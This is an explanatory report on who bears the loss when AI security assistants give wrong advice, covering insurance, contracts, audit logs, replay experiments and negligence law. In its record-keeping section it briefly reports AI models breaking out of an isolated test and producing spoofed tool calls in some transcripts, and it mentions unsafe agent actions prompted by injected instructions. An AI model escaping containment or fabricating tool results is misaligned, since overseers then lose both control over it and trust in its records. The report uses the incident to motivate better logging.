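The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025). The third, CG 35 08, removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work. In July 2026, a lawyer told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

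The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An assistant built on a language model clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether a detector that only gives each alert a risk score does, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

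These exclusions would make little difference in Cases A and B, because general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered either loss anyway. They matter more to organisations that protect physical systems. If an AI adviser at a US water company missed an intruder who then poisoned the supply, injured customers could sue, and CG 40 47 might leave the company without general liability cover for their claims.

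Exclusions in professional liability policies could do more damage to a security provider. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for its directors' and professional liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. If the provider's policy contained this wording, the insurer could refuse to cover the freight company's claim in either case. The provider would then have a financial reason to blame the analyst instead of the assistant, but this might not secure coverage, because the analyst still used AI to reach the decision.

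### Policies that expressly cover AI errors

A few insurers are moving toward covering AI instead of excluding it. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the first notices of policies expressly covering AI have appeared. Two products already on sale show the kind of conditions a buyer can expect.

The reinsurer Munich Re insures performance guarantees for AI systems. A vendor guarantees its customers that a system will meet an agreed measure, and Munich Re, which examines the system first, covers the vendor's cost if the system falls short. The insurance could pay out if a vendor had guaranteed a 1% miss rate and later tests showed 5%. It probably wouldn't pay for Case A alone, because an assistant can miss one attack and still meet the guarantee.

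Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that covers legal claims over harm from underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well a tool works, and the policy applies only if performance later falls below that level. It might therefore cover a security assistant that a model update had made worse at recognising data thefts, but not one that had always confused thefts with backups.

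Either policy could in principle cover a false alarm like the one in Case B, because neither depends on an attack. But a performance guarantee would need a separate measure for wrong recommendations to isolate servers. Armilla's policy covers legal claims, so it wouldn't compensate an organisation whose employee shut down its own server.

### Clauses worth negotiating

Anthropic's and CrowdStrike's standard terms allow amendments that both sides accept in writing, but Microsoft's customer agreement bars customers from modifying it. A British public-sector contract for CrowdStrike products, published on Contracts Finder, required the supplier to hold professional indemnity insurance of at least £1 million per claim. The freight company has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to ask the provider to get the clauses it needs from the vendor.

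| Clause | Benefit in Case A | Vendor's likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | The provider could retest the assistant before analysts relied on the new version | Frequent notices slow down updates, including urgent security fixes | Advance notice of a new model, and later notice of urgent fixes |
| Access to logs | The freight company could find out what the assistant had advised | Logs are expensive to store and may reveal trade secrets or other customers' data | Export of the customer's own records, for an agreed period |
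| Error-rate commitment | The provider could leave or claim a refund if the assistant missed too many attacks | Results depend on the customer's data and on attacks nobody has seen before | A commitment tied to a fixed set of test cases |
| Cooperation after an incident | The vendor would help to reproduce the wrong label | The work takes up staff time, and the findings could be used in a lawsuit | A set number of hours, with confidential findings |
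| Higher cap | The freight company would carry less of the loss | One faulty update could trigger claims from many customers | A higher cap for specified failures, backed by insurance |

Standard notice clauses are too weak to ensure that customers learn of model changes that could worsen security advice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires notice only when an update materially reduces what the service can do. Microsoft's terms allow it to make commercially reasonable changes to its online services. Neither clause would clearly require a warning if a new model were better on average but worse at recognising thefts.

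Access to logs needs to continue after the contract ends. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the parties agree otherwise in writing. A provider that cancelled its contract after Case A could therefore destroy evidence it needed. Cooperation can also be expensive. Under CrowdStrike's terms, a customer pays for the time CrowdStrike spends supplying the customer's confidential information for a lawsuit or government investigation involving the customer.

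An error-rate commitment is difficult to enforce using live attacks. Suppose the vendor promises that its assistant will miss no more than 1% of attacks, and the provider sees 50 attacks a year. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% still has a 9% chance of missing two or more of them. The chance of three or more misses is 1.4%, so the provider would need about three misses in a year to have good evidence of a breach. The 299-attack acceptance test is quicker and lets both sides agree on the correct verdicts in advance. Buyers can't easily rely on each other's results, because terms like CrowdStrike's allow internal comparisons but prohibit customers from publishing performance data.

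The case for a higher cap depends on how often serious mistakes happen. Raising the provider's cap from 240,000 euros to a million exposes it to another 760,000 euros per incident. If each customer has a 1% chance of such an incident each year, the expected cost is 7,600 euros per customer, or about 3% of the annual fee. The provider could reasonably charge for that. Its stronger objection is that the same assistant's mistakes may affect many customers at once. If 30 customers suffered large losses from one bad update, the provider could owe 30 million euros instead of 7.2 million, which might bankrupt it before it had paid them all.

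A higher cap therefore helps only up to the amount the provider can pay. The freight company should ask for proof of professional liability insurance that matches the cap, and check whether the policy excludes claims involving AI and whether its limit applies to each claim or to all customers' claims in a year combined.

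## Keeping records and reconstructing a failure

Any claim under these contracts and policies depends on evidence of what the assistant advised and why the analyst accepted it. In Case A, nobody looks for that evidence until nine days after the theft, and three companies hold parts of it. The vendor has the assistant's logs, the managed provider has the ticket, and the freight company knows when its backups run.

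### What the record should contain

An audit trail for AI advice should help an outsider answer five questions:

1. What information did the adviser receive?
2. What advice did it give?
3. What did the analyst see?
4. What did the analyst do, and why?
5. What would probably have happened if the advice had been different, or if the analyst hadn't seen it?

Records made at the time can answer questions 1 to 4. Question 5 requires an experiment, which is possible only if someone can run the adviser again on the same information.

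The table shows a complete record for Case A, with some further invented details. In this version, the freight company moved its nightly backup from 02:00 to 04:00 three weeks before the theft, but nobody updated the copy of the schedule that the assistant used.

| Question | Field | Entry for Case A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert and evidence snapshot | Bulk file access at 02:10, with data going to an outside address, and a copy of the logs at that moment |
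| 1 | Full prompt and retrieved documents | The vendor's instructions, the alert and a backup schedule giving 02:00 |
| 1 | Model and configuration version | Model requested, exact version that answered, and version 14 of the instructions |
| 1 | Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, no fixed seed |
| 1 | Tool calls and results | Searches for the schedule and the account's history, but not for the outside address |
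| 2 and 3 | Output as generated and as displayed | "Scheduled backup", with a short explanation. The outside address was in a closed panel |
| 3 | Time on screen | Three minutes, without opening the panel |
| 4 | Identity, permissions and workload | Analyst 7, allowed to close alerts alone, with 60 waiting |
| 4 | Decision and reason | Closed as harmless at 02:13 because the activity "matches the schedule" |
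| 4 | Action taken | None apart from closing the alert |
| 5 | Result | Ransomware attack nine days later, after which the provider corrected the verdict |

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. A seed is a starting number that makes the same random choices repeatable.

The displayed output needs its own record because the analyst may see less than the assistant generates. In this version of Case A, the analyst had to click to see the most important clue. A record of how long the output was on screen shows whether the analyst had time to find the clue, but it doesn't prove that the analyst was reading.

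Analysts should give a reason for agreeing with the AI's advice as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreement becomes the quicker choice. Choosing a reason from a short list takes a few seconds, though a SOC can require a written sentence before an analyst isolates a critical server.

The record should include tool results taken directly from the tools, because an investigator with only the model's transcript might mistake an invented search for a real one. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

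### What the AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and helping deployers monitor its operation.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar rule for security assistants would require a record of the analyst's identity in Case A, but not of the analyst's reasons.

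The law leaves the details of logging to a European standard. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, looked for more detail in the Commission's request for that standard. The request describes the standard's contents in 32 words, which refer back to the law by requiring the standard to cover everything in Article 12. A draft of the standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific.

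*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty and still be poor evidence of human oversight. If the vendor's log for Case A contained only the time, the alert and the label, it would prove that the assistant ran, but not that the analyst had a realistic chance to overrule it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes closing this gap by also recording changes of authority, instances of human oversight, attempts to repair mistakes, and the owner of the final decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. A company needs to show who reviewed the output, what they could decide, what should have made them intervene and where they could escalate the problem.

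### Logging standards and real systems

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. DIN, the German standards body, lists a 2026 edition in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft, which covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The draft also describes what to record about errors, including their severity, whether anyone escalated them and any attempts at recovery. These error records help when software fails visibly, but the assistant in Case A ran normally and returned a wrong label, so it would have produced no error message. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a particular one, so two compliant products could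 keep very different records.

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software records its activity. Its conventions for generative AI come closer to capturing the information needed for a replay. They define fields for the messages a model receives and produces, including tool calls and their results. A list from version 1.27 also includes temperature and other sampling settings.

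According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event that stores chat history is opt-in. A SOC could install compatible software without turning this event on, and discover after an incident that it had recorded the time and model of every request but none of the prompts.

Some systems add information about people. *Traccia* (2026) builds on OpenTelemetry by recording the reviewer's identity, approval decision and comments. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that links AI sessions to their outcome, such as a change to a program. Their format requires an accountable owner but makes the reviewer and the model optional, so a valid record could omit two of the facts an investigator needs most. They designed it mainly for software development and don't report any results from using it.

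The table compares these approaches with the needs of Case A. It also includes NIST's incident guide and the agent that researchers built for a university SOC.

| Approach | What it covers | What a SOC should add or confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Nearly every specific field, because the vendor chooses the detail |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Times, components, errors, human interventions and, where privacy permits, user identities | Full prompt, displayed output, time on screen and reason for agreeing |
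| OpenTelemetry | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and model settings | Analyst's identity, view, decision and reason |
| Kainan and Hershman | Models, tools, documents, session logs and an accountable owner | Compulsory reviewer and model fields, time on screen and reason |
| NIST incident guide | Integrity and provenance of incident records | Fields specific to AI advice |
| University SOC agent | Messages, tool calls, raw results, model and instruction versions, and the signed report | Time on screen, and the analyst's reason if the report omits it |

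The reasons that Microsoft's alert triage agent records help an analyst review a decision, but a replay needs the underlying prompt and evidence.

Mahale derives 12 requirements for records from the experiments an investigator might run. Some only let the investigator put the steps in order. Others let the investigator change one step while keeping the rest the same, which requires details of the servers and software that ran the model and of how it made each random choice. Mahale considers the random choices the most important detail to plan for, because recording them takes no extra effort if designers include it from the start but is impossible to add afterwards. The requirements haven't been tested in a live system, and a SOC that rents a model may need the vendor's help to meet them.

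Several companies or agents can also each hold part of the record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that there may then be no single log of the whole decision. In Case A, the vendor and the provider should attach the same identifier to each alert. Otherwise, an investigator would have to match their records by time, which is unreliable when one analyst handles dozens of alerts an hour.

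### Storage and retention

Storage is affordable even for a busy SOC. Suppose an AI adviser handles 1,000 alerts a day and makes 30 model calls for each, and every call produces 40 kilobytes of text:

1,000 × 30 × 40 kilobytes = 1.2 gigabytes a day

This comes to about 440 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's records would cost about 9 euros a month. Backups, searches and large pieces of evidence, such as traffic recordings, would cost extra.

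Mahale also requires a record of the probabilities from which the model chose each word or word fragment, or an adequate summary of them. Storing them in full could be far more expensive. If a model chooses among 100,000 fragments and writes 500 of them per call, storing every probability in two bytes takes 100 megabytes per call, or 3 terabytes a day at 30,000 calls a day. Most SOCs should leave this out and accept less precise replays.

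The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and deployers to do the same under Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

Six months of logs would be enough for Case A, but not for an attacker who stays hidden for eight months. Mahale points out that vendors must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, about 20 times as long as its logs. An investigator could therefore have a description of how the assistant was supposed to work but no record of what it did during the incident. Mahale recommends keeping both for the same period.

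A SOC would find it hard to justify keeping records of every alert for ten years, because the logs contain personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a year, and then only the versions, verdicts, decisions and reasons. When the SOC learns of an incident, it should stop deleting records of any alert that might be related.

### Personal data, secrets and lawsuits

Prompts may contain employees' names, customers' files and passwords. *Traccia* removes sensitive information before storing a record, which reduces the damage if an attacker steals the logs. But replaying a record with missing information may produce a different answer. In Case A, removing the outside address would destroy the clue that distinguished the theft from a backup.

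A safer method is to encrypt the original prompt and give analysts a redacted copy for everyday use. Opening the original could require approval from two people, one of them outside the SOC. However, the SOC should replace passwords with placeholders before they reach the model, because nobody needs a working password to investigate advice.

A managed provider must also keep each customer's records separate. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that each customer got its own server. If the provider sends the freight company a log to explain Case A, the log shouldn't reveal which other customers had alerts in the queue.

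Recording time on screen creates a different privacy problem because it monitors employees. If managers use these records to rank analysts by speed, analysts may rush or leave windows open to look thorough. The SOC should use the records only for investigations and tests of its review process, and tell staff what it collects.

Detailed records can also hurt the company that keeps them, since a court may order it to disclose them. A provider might prefer not to record that an analyst had 60 alerts waiting. But without records, it would struggle to show that it had tested the assistant or that the analyst had followed procedure. The analyst would suffer most from missing records, because the signed ticket would then be the only evidence.

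### Making changes detectable

The provider or vendor has a motive to alter an embarrassing record, so other parties need a way to detect changes. A common method is a hash chain. A hash is a short value that software calculates from data, and even a small change to the data changes the hash.

A toy version shows how the chain works. It starts with a hash of 7. Each later hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 5, adding a number that represents the new record, and dividing by 101.

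1. The alert is record 12. Its hash is 5 × 7 + 12 = 47.
2. The assistant's answer is record 45. Its hash is 5 × 47 + 45 = 280, which leaves a remainder of 78.
3. The analyst's decision is record 30. Its hash is 5 × 78 + 30 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16.
4. Someone later changes the assistant's answer from 45 to 44. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 47, 77 and 11, so the last two hashes no longer match the originals.

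Anyone could cheat this toy calculation by finding other numbers that give the same result. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash. To limit this, the provider can send its latest hash to the freight company every hour. If the company received a hash at 03:00, the provider could no longer secretly change what the log said about 02:10. It could still tamper with records made since the last hash it sent.

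A hash chain also has to allow for the deletion of personal data. If the provider stores each prompt separately and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the prompt without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to the prompt before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a short item, such as a name, by hashing likely guesses.

Kainan and Hershman use digital signatures, which show who produced a record and whether anyone has changed it. They note that a valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and doesn't prevent deletion. The same limits apply to hash chains. If the assistant's software never recorded the outside address, the chain will preserve an incomplete record.

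### Preserving the evidence in Case A

Investigators should first stop anything that might destroy evidence. The provider suspends automatic deletion and copies the ticket, the alert and the display records. The freight company saves both versions of its backup schedule. The vendor preserves its logs and the exact model and instructions the assistant used.

The parties should copy the assistant's existing configuration before anyone changes it. An engineer who updates the schedule immediately may prevent another mistake but also remove the best explanation for this one.

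The investigator also needs the original results of every tool call, because an assistant that repeats a lookup may get information that didn't exist at 02:10. After nine days, for example, a reputation service may list the outside address as malicious because of this attack.

The vendor may have retired the model, in which case only a similar version is available. The investigator can test how similar it is by running it on a few hundred other alerts from the same week and comparing its verdicts with the recorded ones. If the verdicts often differ, replaying the original alert on it gives only weak evidence about the original mistake.

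### Replaying the advice

Reading the record isn't enough to establish why the assistant gave a wrong answer. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a language model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, and an analyst warned that its citations aren't always reliable. If the assistant cited the backup schedule, the schedule may have led to the answer, or the assistant may have cited it to support an answer it would have given anyway.

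In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to studies that ask people or AI models to read a transcript and name the cause of a failure, because a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best AI judges correctly identify the faulty step about 14% of the time. Mahale cautions that this figure is an average of four test settings. It also comes from a 2025 benchmark, so newer models may do better.

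An investigator can instead run the assistant again with something changed, but should first repeat the run many times unchanged, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Mahale describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. It gave 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). The answers differed because the server's workload affected how it grouped requests, which slightly changed the calculations. With software designed to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were the same.

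Kim and colleagues repeated security questions and found that differently worded answers sometimes gave the same advice. The investigator in Case A should therefore count the verdicts in the answers rather than compare their wording.

Suppose the assistant labels the theft a backup in 83 of 100 runs with nothing changed. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run error rate is about 75% to 89%, so the original mistake was not a rare result. If it had made the mistake in only three runs, random variation would be a better explanation.

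### Changing one factor at a time

The investigator then changes one part of the input and repeats the 100 runs. The results below are invented.

| Change | "Backup" labels in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Current schedule instead of the old one | 9 |
| Unrelated document of the same length instead of the schedule | 46 |
| Newer model with the old schedule | 79 |

The old schedule clearly mattered, since replacing it with the current one nearly eliminated the mistake. But the assistant also chose "backup" in almost half the runs with no schedule, so part of the problem was in the assistant itself. The newer model's result is close enough to the original that the difference could be due to chance, so an upgrade probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

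Replacing the schedule with an unrelated document of the same length avoids shortening the prompt, which alone might affect the answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list such length-matched substitutes among four ways to test an explanation. Another is to change only the text's apparent source. In an experiment they cite, the rate at which models corrected identical wrong claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claims were moved between a model's own reasoning and messages from users or tools. The record should therefore show where each piece of text came from.

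Replaying the assistant explains only the advice. To find out why the analyst accepted it, the provider can test other analysts who don't know about the incident. It puts the alert in an ordinary queue, allows three minutes and randomly assigns each analyst to one of three displays. Suppose that each group has 20 analysts, with these results:

| Label shown | Analysts who closed the alert |
|---|---|
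| "Scheduled backup" | 13 (65%) |
| No label | 5 (25%) |
| "Suspicious" | 2 (10%) |

The wrong label raised the closure rate by 40 percentage points compared with no label. Because the groups were so small, the true increase could be from about 12 to 68 points. A provider with fewer analysts could have each one review several similar alerts, but it would have to account for the same person making several decisions.

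The two experiments together give an approximate answer to question 5. If the assistant labels the alert "suspicious" whenever it doesn't call it a backup, the chance that an analyst closes the alert is:

Old schedule: 0.83 × 0.65 + 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 56%

Current schedule: 0.09 × 0.65 + 0.91 × 0.10 ≈ 15%

Hiding the label would reduce the chance from 56% to 25% with the old schedule. With the current schedule, it would raise the chance from 15% to 25%, because analysts would lose a warning that is usually right. This assumes that analysts without a label do equally well with either schedule. The provider should therefore fix the schedule before deciding whether to hide labels.

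### Classifying the cause

The pattern of results points to the kind of cause and to who can fix it.

| Result | Likely cause | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged runs rarely repeat the mistake | Random variation | Vendor or provider, by requiring repeated answers for costly decisions |
| Correct information prevents the mistake | Missing or outdated context | Customer and provider |
| The mistake persists with correct information | Model or its instructions | Vendor |
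| Analysts make the mistake mainly when they see the label | Automation bias | Provider, and vendor if the display hides evidence |
| Analysts make the mistake even without the label | Too little time, training or evidence | Provider |

Case A fits more than one row. Outdated context was the main cause of the wrong label, and the assistant's tendency to guess "backup" without a schedule also contributed. Automation bias made the analyst more likely to accept the label.

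These results don't establish percentages of blame. If a loss occurs only when two things go wrong, fixing either one prevents it, so testing each separately makes both look fully responsible. Shah addresses this with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. In a simulated failure that required two mistakes, the mistakes scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step scored close to zero. This is a sensible way to divide causal influence, but it doesn't show which company had a duty to update the schedule.

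Investigators should also be careful with patterns across many incidents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of unsafe AI actions and found that 85% involved instructions that had arrived through online services. But they noticed that 85% of the test tasks used those services, so the figure did not show that the services were especially dangerous. Similarly, if most of an assistant's mistakes involve backups, the vendor should first check what share of the assistant's alerts involve backups.

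### What a replay cannot prove

A replay may fail to reproduce the original conditions even when the saved data looks identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment at 24 points, then compared runs from the restored snapshots with the original run. A fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, and tools failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

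Runs restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other but could differ from the original run, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Comparing the restored runs only with one another would have missed the difference. Once the researchers saved that position, every restored run matched the original. The final scores were the same even when the runs differed, so the effect on an AI adviser's verdict is unknown. An investigator should still check replays against the original results.

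Rerunning a step can also make it look important when it is irrelevant. When an agent reruns an early step, it makes all its later decisions again, and one of those may change the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a rerun still changes the result. Mahale compared this rule with a method that keeps the later random choices the same. The two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs, because Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's method finds the step whose own action made the difference.

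*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. It replaces a step, reruns everything after it, and treats the step as responsible if any of several replacements leads to success. When results vary, this test can blame the wrong step. If an irrelevant change has a 3% chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 46% of the time. Comparing 100 changed runs with 100 unchanged ones, as in Case A, reduces this problem.

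A result of zero can mislead too. In one of Mahale's examples, a search returns a value s of 0 or 1, and a later tool call normally copies it to t. The outcome depends equally on both:

y = 0.5s + 0.5t

In this example, the outcome is y = 0.5s + 0.5t, where s is the search result and t is the value from the tool call. If t = s, changing s from 1 to 0 changes y from 1 to 0. But in one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the value, so t = 1 − s and y = 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5, whatever the search returns. An investigator who replayed that run with a different search result and the same random choices would find no effect, although the search influenced the outcome in two ways that cancelled out. Similarly, in a security operations center (SOC), a document might make an assistant more likely to call something a backup while also prompting a later check that raises a warning.

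Some steps are too dangerous to repeat. For example, an investigator of Case B can't isolate the dispatch server another 100 times, so the replay has to use recorded or simulated results. These results can show how often the assistant would recommend isolation, but not how a live server would have responded to a different action.

Even a good replay gives only probabilities. The figures for Case A suggest that an up-to-date schedule would have reduced the chance of closing the alert from 56% to 15%. They can't prove that this analyst would have kept the alert open that night, or that doing so would have stopped the ransomware attack.

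## Court claims: negligence and product liability

The freight company can still win a lawsuit with replay results that fall short of certainty, because in many countries a civil claimant only has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. The company could sue for breach of contract, within the limits it agreed to. It could also sue for negligence, where it would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty through carelessness, and that the breach caused it a loss. Product liability is a separate route, in which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless.

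No court appears to have decided whether a security team was negligent for following wrong advice from an AI. The closest cases concern a faulty security update, a help desk that allegedly gave passwords to a hacker, and an airline's chatbot. Only the chatbot case has produced a final decision.

### Who owes a duty of care

The managed provider has the clearest duty to the freight company, which hired it to watch for attacks. In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge held that a customer can sue for negligence in performing a contractual duty, rejecting the argument that the contract alone governs the relationship, as Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports. Calvary Design Team had sued its IT consultant and its storage supplier after an attacker deleted its stored data and it paid a $4 million ransom to recover it, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack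 can sue IT firms for negligence*. The ruling only lets the claims proceed, and a clause in the consultant's contract may still limit what Calvary can recover.

The table applies the four elements to each possible defendant in Case A, using the later details about the outdated backup schedule and the hidden panel.

| Defendant | Duty to the freight company | Possible breach | Main difficulty with causation or loss |
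|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Uncertain, and the employer normally pays for employees' negligence | Closed the alert without opening the panel that showed the outside address | Another analyst under the same pressure might have done the same |
| Managed provider | Likely | Didn't test the assistant on backups, and left one analyst with 60 alerts | Showing that an investigation would have stopped the ransomware |
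| Vendor | Uncertain, because the two companies have no contract | Put the most important clue in a closed panel | The provider had agreed to check the output, and the loss may be purely financial |
| Model developer | Unlikely | Released a model that guessed "backup" without a schedule | Several other companies' decisions came between the model and the loss |

Courts in many countries could reduce the freight company's compensation if it should have told the provider that its backups had moved to 04:00. A 25% reduction would cut a claim for 4 million euros to 3 million, before any contractual cap.

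In Case B, the duties are the same but the breach is different. The provider may have been careless to let an analyst isolate the dispatch server without calling the customer first, because a phone call takes a few minutes and the stoppage cost 600,000 euros.

### When following or ignoring advice is careless

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The rule for deciding when to review AI advice has the same form. If reviewers catch 54% of errors and a missed attack costs 400,000 euros on average, skipping a 50-euro review looks careless once more than about one in 4,300 closures is wrong. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but many weigh the same factors. They should judge the provider on what it could have known beforehand, so the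 relevant figure is the average loss of 400,000 euros, not the 4 million that Case A turned out to cost.

Following an AI assistant's advice is easier to defend when the SOC has tested the assistant for that task and the analyst has no sign that the answer is wrong. It is harder to defend when the evidence on screen contradicts the advice, or when the action could stop a business from operating. Showing that every SOC relies on its assistant in the same way isn't always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

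The same reasoning could eventually make it careless to work without an AI adviser. If an adviser prevented two missed attacks a year, it would save the provider's customers 800,000 euros on average. A provider that refused to spend 200,000 euros on such an adviser would struggle to justify that decision.

That argument is still weak in practice. A radio brought the same forecast to every tug, but an adviser that performs well in a published test may lack information about a particular customer's routines. A claimant would need evidence that an available product would have detected this attack without raising so many false alarms that analysts missed the warning. The case is stronger against a SOC that already has an adviser and ignores its warning. Even then, an analyst who investigates and reaches a different conclusion for stated reasons has probably taken reasonable care, unlike one who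 dismisses the warning unread.

Courts also need to apply the same standard to analysts who wrongly overrule AI advice and analysts who wrongly accept it. Otherwise employers would have a legal reason, as well as a managerial one, to prefer analysts who always agree with the AI.

### What Delta and Clorox add

*Delta v. CrowdStrike* is about how carefully a vendor must test its product. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024.

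In May 2025, the judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong" (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass, meaning unauthorised access to Delta's machines. The judge dismissed the product liability claim (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). The contract and Georgia law may cap any damages (AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

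The case is still at the evidence-gathering stage, according to CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter ending in April 2026. The 2025 ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was negligent, because the judge had to assume when ruling that the claimant's allegations were true.

Delta's argument about testing is harder to make against an AI adviser. The CrowdStrike update crashed the computers it was incompatible with, so one test could have exposed the fault. An adviser that mislabels a type of theft 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing a single test. The assistant in Case A is closer to the CrowdStrike example because it repeated its mistake in 83 of 100 replays. Three runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but only if the vendor had tested it with an outdated schedule.

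*Clorox v. Cognizant* concerns a service provider's conduct. Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, had outsourced its employee help desk to the IT company Cognizant. Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned in 2023 and asked for login details, and that "Cognizant handed the credentials right over" (Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). Clorox sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*), and is seeking $380 million.

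Cognizant replies that it performed a narrow help desk service and wasn't responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity. It also calls Clorox's own security system "inept", according to Cyber Daily. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The contract capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and for some duties concerning data, so the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at the outset, according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*.

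The ruling suggests how the parties in Case A might argue, though it doesn't decide whether Cognizant was grossly negligent. The vendor could use Cognizant's first defence by arguing that it sold a triage aid and never agreed to protect the freight company. The managed provider couldn't, because it sold monitoring, but it could use the second defence by blaming the freight company for the outdated schedule. Both would try hard to show ordinary carelessness at most, since gross negligence can remove a cap on liability.

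### Whether care would have prevented the loss

The freight company must also show that it would have avoided the loss if the defendant had been careful. In the invented replay of Case A, about 56 of 100 analysts would close the alert with the old schedule and about 15 with the current one. If those 15 would have closed it either way, the old schedule explains the other 41 closures:

(56 − 15) / 56 ≈ 73%

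So there is a 73% chance that a current schedule would have kept this alert open. The company then has to show that opening an investigation would have stopped the ransomware. If the chance of that was 80%, the combined chance is about 59% and the claim succeeds, but at 60% the combined chance is about 44% and the claim fails. To win, the company needs to show a chance above about 68% that an investigation would have stopped the ransomware.

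A defendant could object that these figures are averages from small groups of analysts. Some legal systems are less strict about the threshold. French courts, for instance, can award part of a loss to a claimant who lost a real chance of avoiding it.

Causation is harder to prove for the stolen data than for the ransomware. The transfer was already under way at 02:10, and a proper check takes about 15 minutes. If the attacker copied the files on the 8,000 people in the first ten minutes, a careful analyst would have been too late to prevent the theft. That analyst would still have had nine days to prevent the ransomware attack.

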